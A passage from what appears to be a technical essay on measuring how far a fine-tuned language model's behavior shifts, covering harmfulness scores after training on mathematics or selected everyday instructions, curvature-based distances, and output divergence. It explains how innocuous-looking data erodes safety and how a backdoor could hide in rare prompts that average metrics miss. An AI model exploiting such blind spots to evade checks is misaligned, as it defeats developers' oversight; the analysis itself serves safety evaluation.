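| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 random everyday instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 |
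| 100 everyday instructions selected for their expected effect | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The Qwen model became much less cautious after training on 100 mathematics problems, though nobody had searched for problems that would do this. The Llama model hardly changed. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, its score after the mathematics problems was 1.10, slightly below the starting point, so the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness is not quite right. For everyday instructions, selection made a large difference. Training Llama on 100 random instructions raised its score to 1.76, while training it on 100 selected ones raised it to 3.70.

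These results weaken the defense of premise 2 but do not defeat it. Ordinary training can cause unwanted behavior well outside the subject of the training data, and when that data is bad, training a single rank-1 adapter can be enough to cause it. But a small dataset or a small adapter does not guarantee that the weight change has a small norm. None of these studies shows harmless data producing a broad new behavior through a demonstrably tiny weight change in a model that otherwise works well.

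### A distance that takes direction into account

The norm treats all directions alike, although a model may be very sensitive to some and indifferent to others. A better distance would give more weight to the sensitive ones. The usual starting point is curvature, which describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. (The loss is the model's error on some set of examples.) If the tested model is at a low point of the loss, where the slope is zero, a small change d raises the loss by about

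½ dᵀ H d

Here d is the list of changes to all the weights, and H is the matrix of curvatures. A change of norm s along a single direction with curvature h raises the loss by ½ × h × s². An update of norm 0.1 therefore raises the loss by 0.005 along a direction of curvature 1, and by 50 along a direction of curvature 10,000.

Random updates raise the loss so little because, by the same formula, their average effect depends on the curvature averaged over all directions. Suppose a model has a billion weights, with curvature 10,000 in 100 directions and zero in all others. The average curvature is then 0.001, and a random update of size 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.000005 on average. An update of the same size along one of the 100 sharp directions raises it ten million times as much.

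H has one row and one column for each of the model's weights, so nobody can compute it in full for a large model. Springer and colleagues used a compressed approximation based on 100 safe answers to calculate how strongly each update overlapped with the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, this overlap score was higher for most of the datasets that damaged safety than for the benign ones. However, it did not flag the 100 selected everyday instructions, and with LoRA it was not clearly related to the damage. The score is promising as a warning sign, but a low score is not evidence that an update is safe.

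#### Why the estimate fails for large changes

The estimate assumes that the slope and curvature at the starting point describe the loss along the whole path to the new weights. That assumption is already doubtful in the example, where the predicted rise in loss is 50. A language model that guesses evenly among 32,000 tokens has a loss of only about 10.4 per token, so the prediction indicates that the loss would be very high, but not how high. For an exponent flip that changes a weight by 10^36, the formula's result is meaningless.

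The estimate can also err in the other direction, as super weights show. The curvature for a single weight equals the square of its input times the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. Subramanian and colleagues argue from this that a super weight, with an input about 1,000 times the typical size, has about a million times the usual curvature. Yet Yu and colleagues found that modest increases in a super weight did little harm. Normalization may be the reason, because once one entry is much larger than the rest, increasing it further changes little. The curvature of the loss with respect to the output could then be tiny, and a curvature estimate made at the weight's trained value could miss the severe damage caused by setting the weight to zero.

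Training follows a curved path because the slope changes as the weights move. Springer and colleagues show that an update can therefore start at right angles to the sensitive directions and still bend toward them. Under their conditions, movement into those directions initially grows at least as fast as t², where t is training time, and the harm at least as fast as t⁴. Doubling a short training run could then multiply the harm by 16. Their experiments support the claim that curvature is concentrated in a few directions, but they did not test the fourth-power growth. The Llama model was nearly unharmed, so the conditions may not always hold.

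#### Low curvature and new behavior

Curvature shows how much an update would damage performance on the examples used to calculate it, so a low value suggests that an old ability has survived but doesn't rule out a new one. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning improves reasoning mainly by moving along directions of low curvature, which leave the model's existing structure largely intact. If they are right, some of the most valuable changes in behavior would look small by this measure, and unwanted ones could too.

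### Comparing behavior instead of weights

The most direct remedy is to measure the distance between the two models' outputs. One can give both models the same prompts and compare the probabilities they assign to each answer. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. Suppose the tested model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.9 and the updated one with probability 0.5. The divergence on that choice is

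0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

Springer and colleagues prove that, for very small updates, the curvature formula approximates the average of this divergence over the chosen prompts. Unlike the formula, the divergence remains meaningful when the weights change a lot. But calculating the divergence requires running the updated model, so it is already a test of behavior.

The average divergence also depends on which prompts are tested. If an update changes the answer completely on one prompt in a million, with a divergence of 10 there and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.00001. A backdoor could produce this pattern. Developers therefore need to look at the largest differences as well as the average, and to include prompts from outside the subject of the new training. A small distance in the weights can help them decide what to test first, but they can't predict the test results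 from it.
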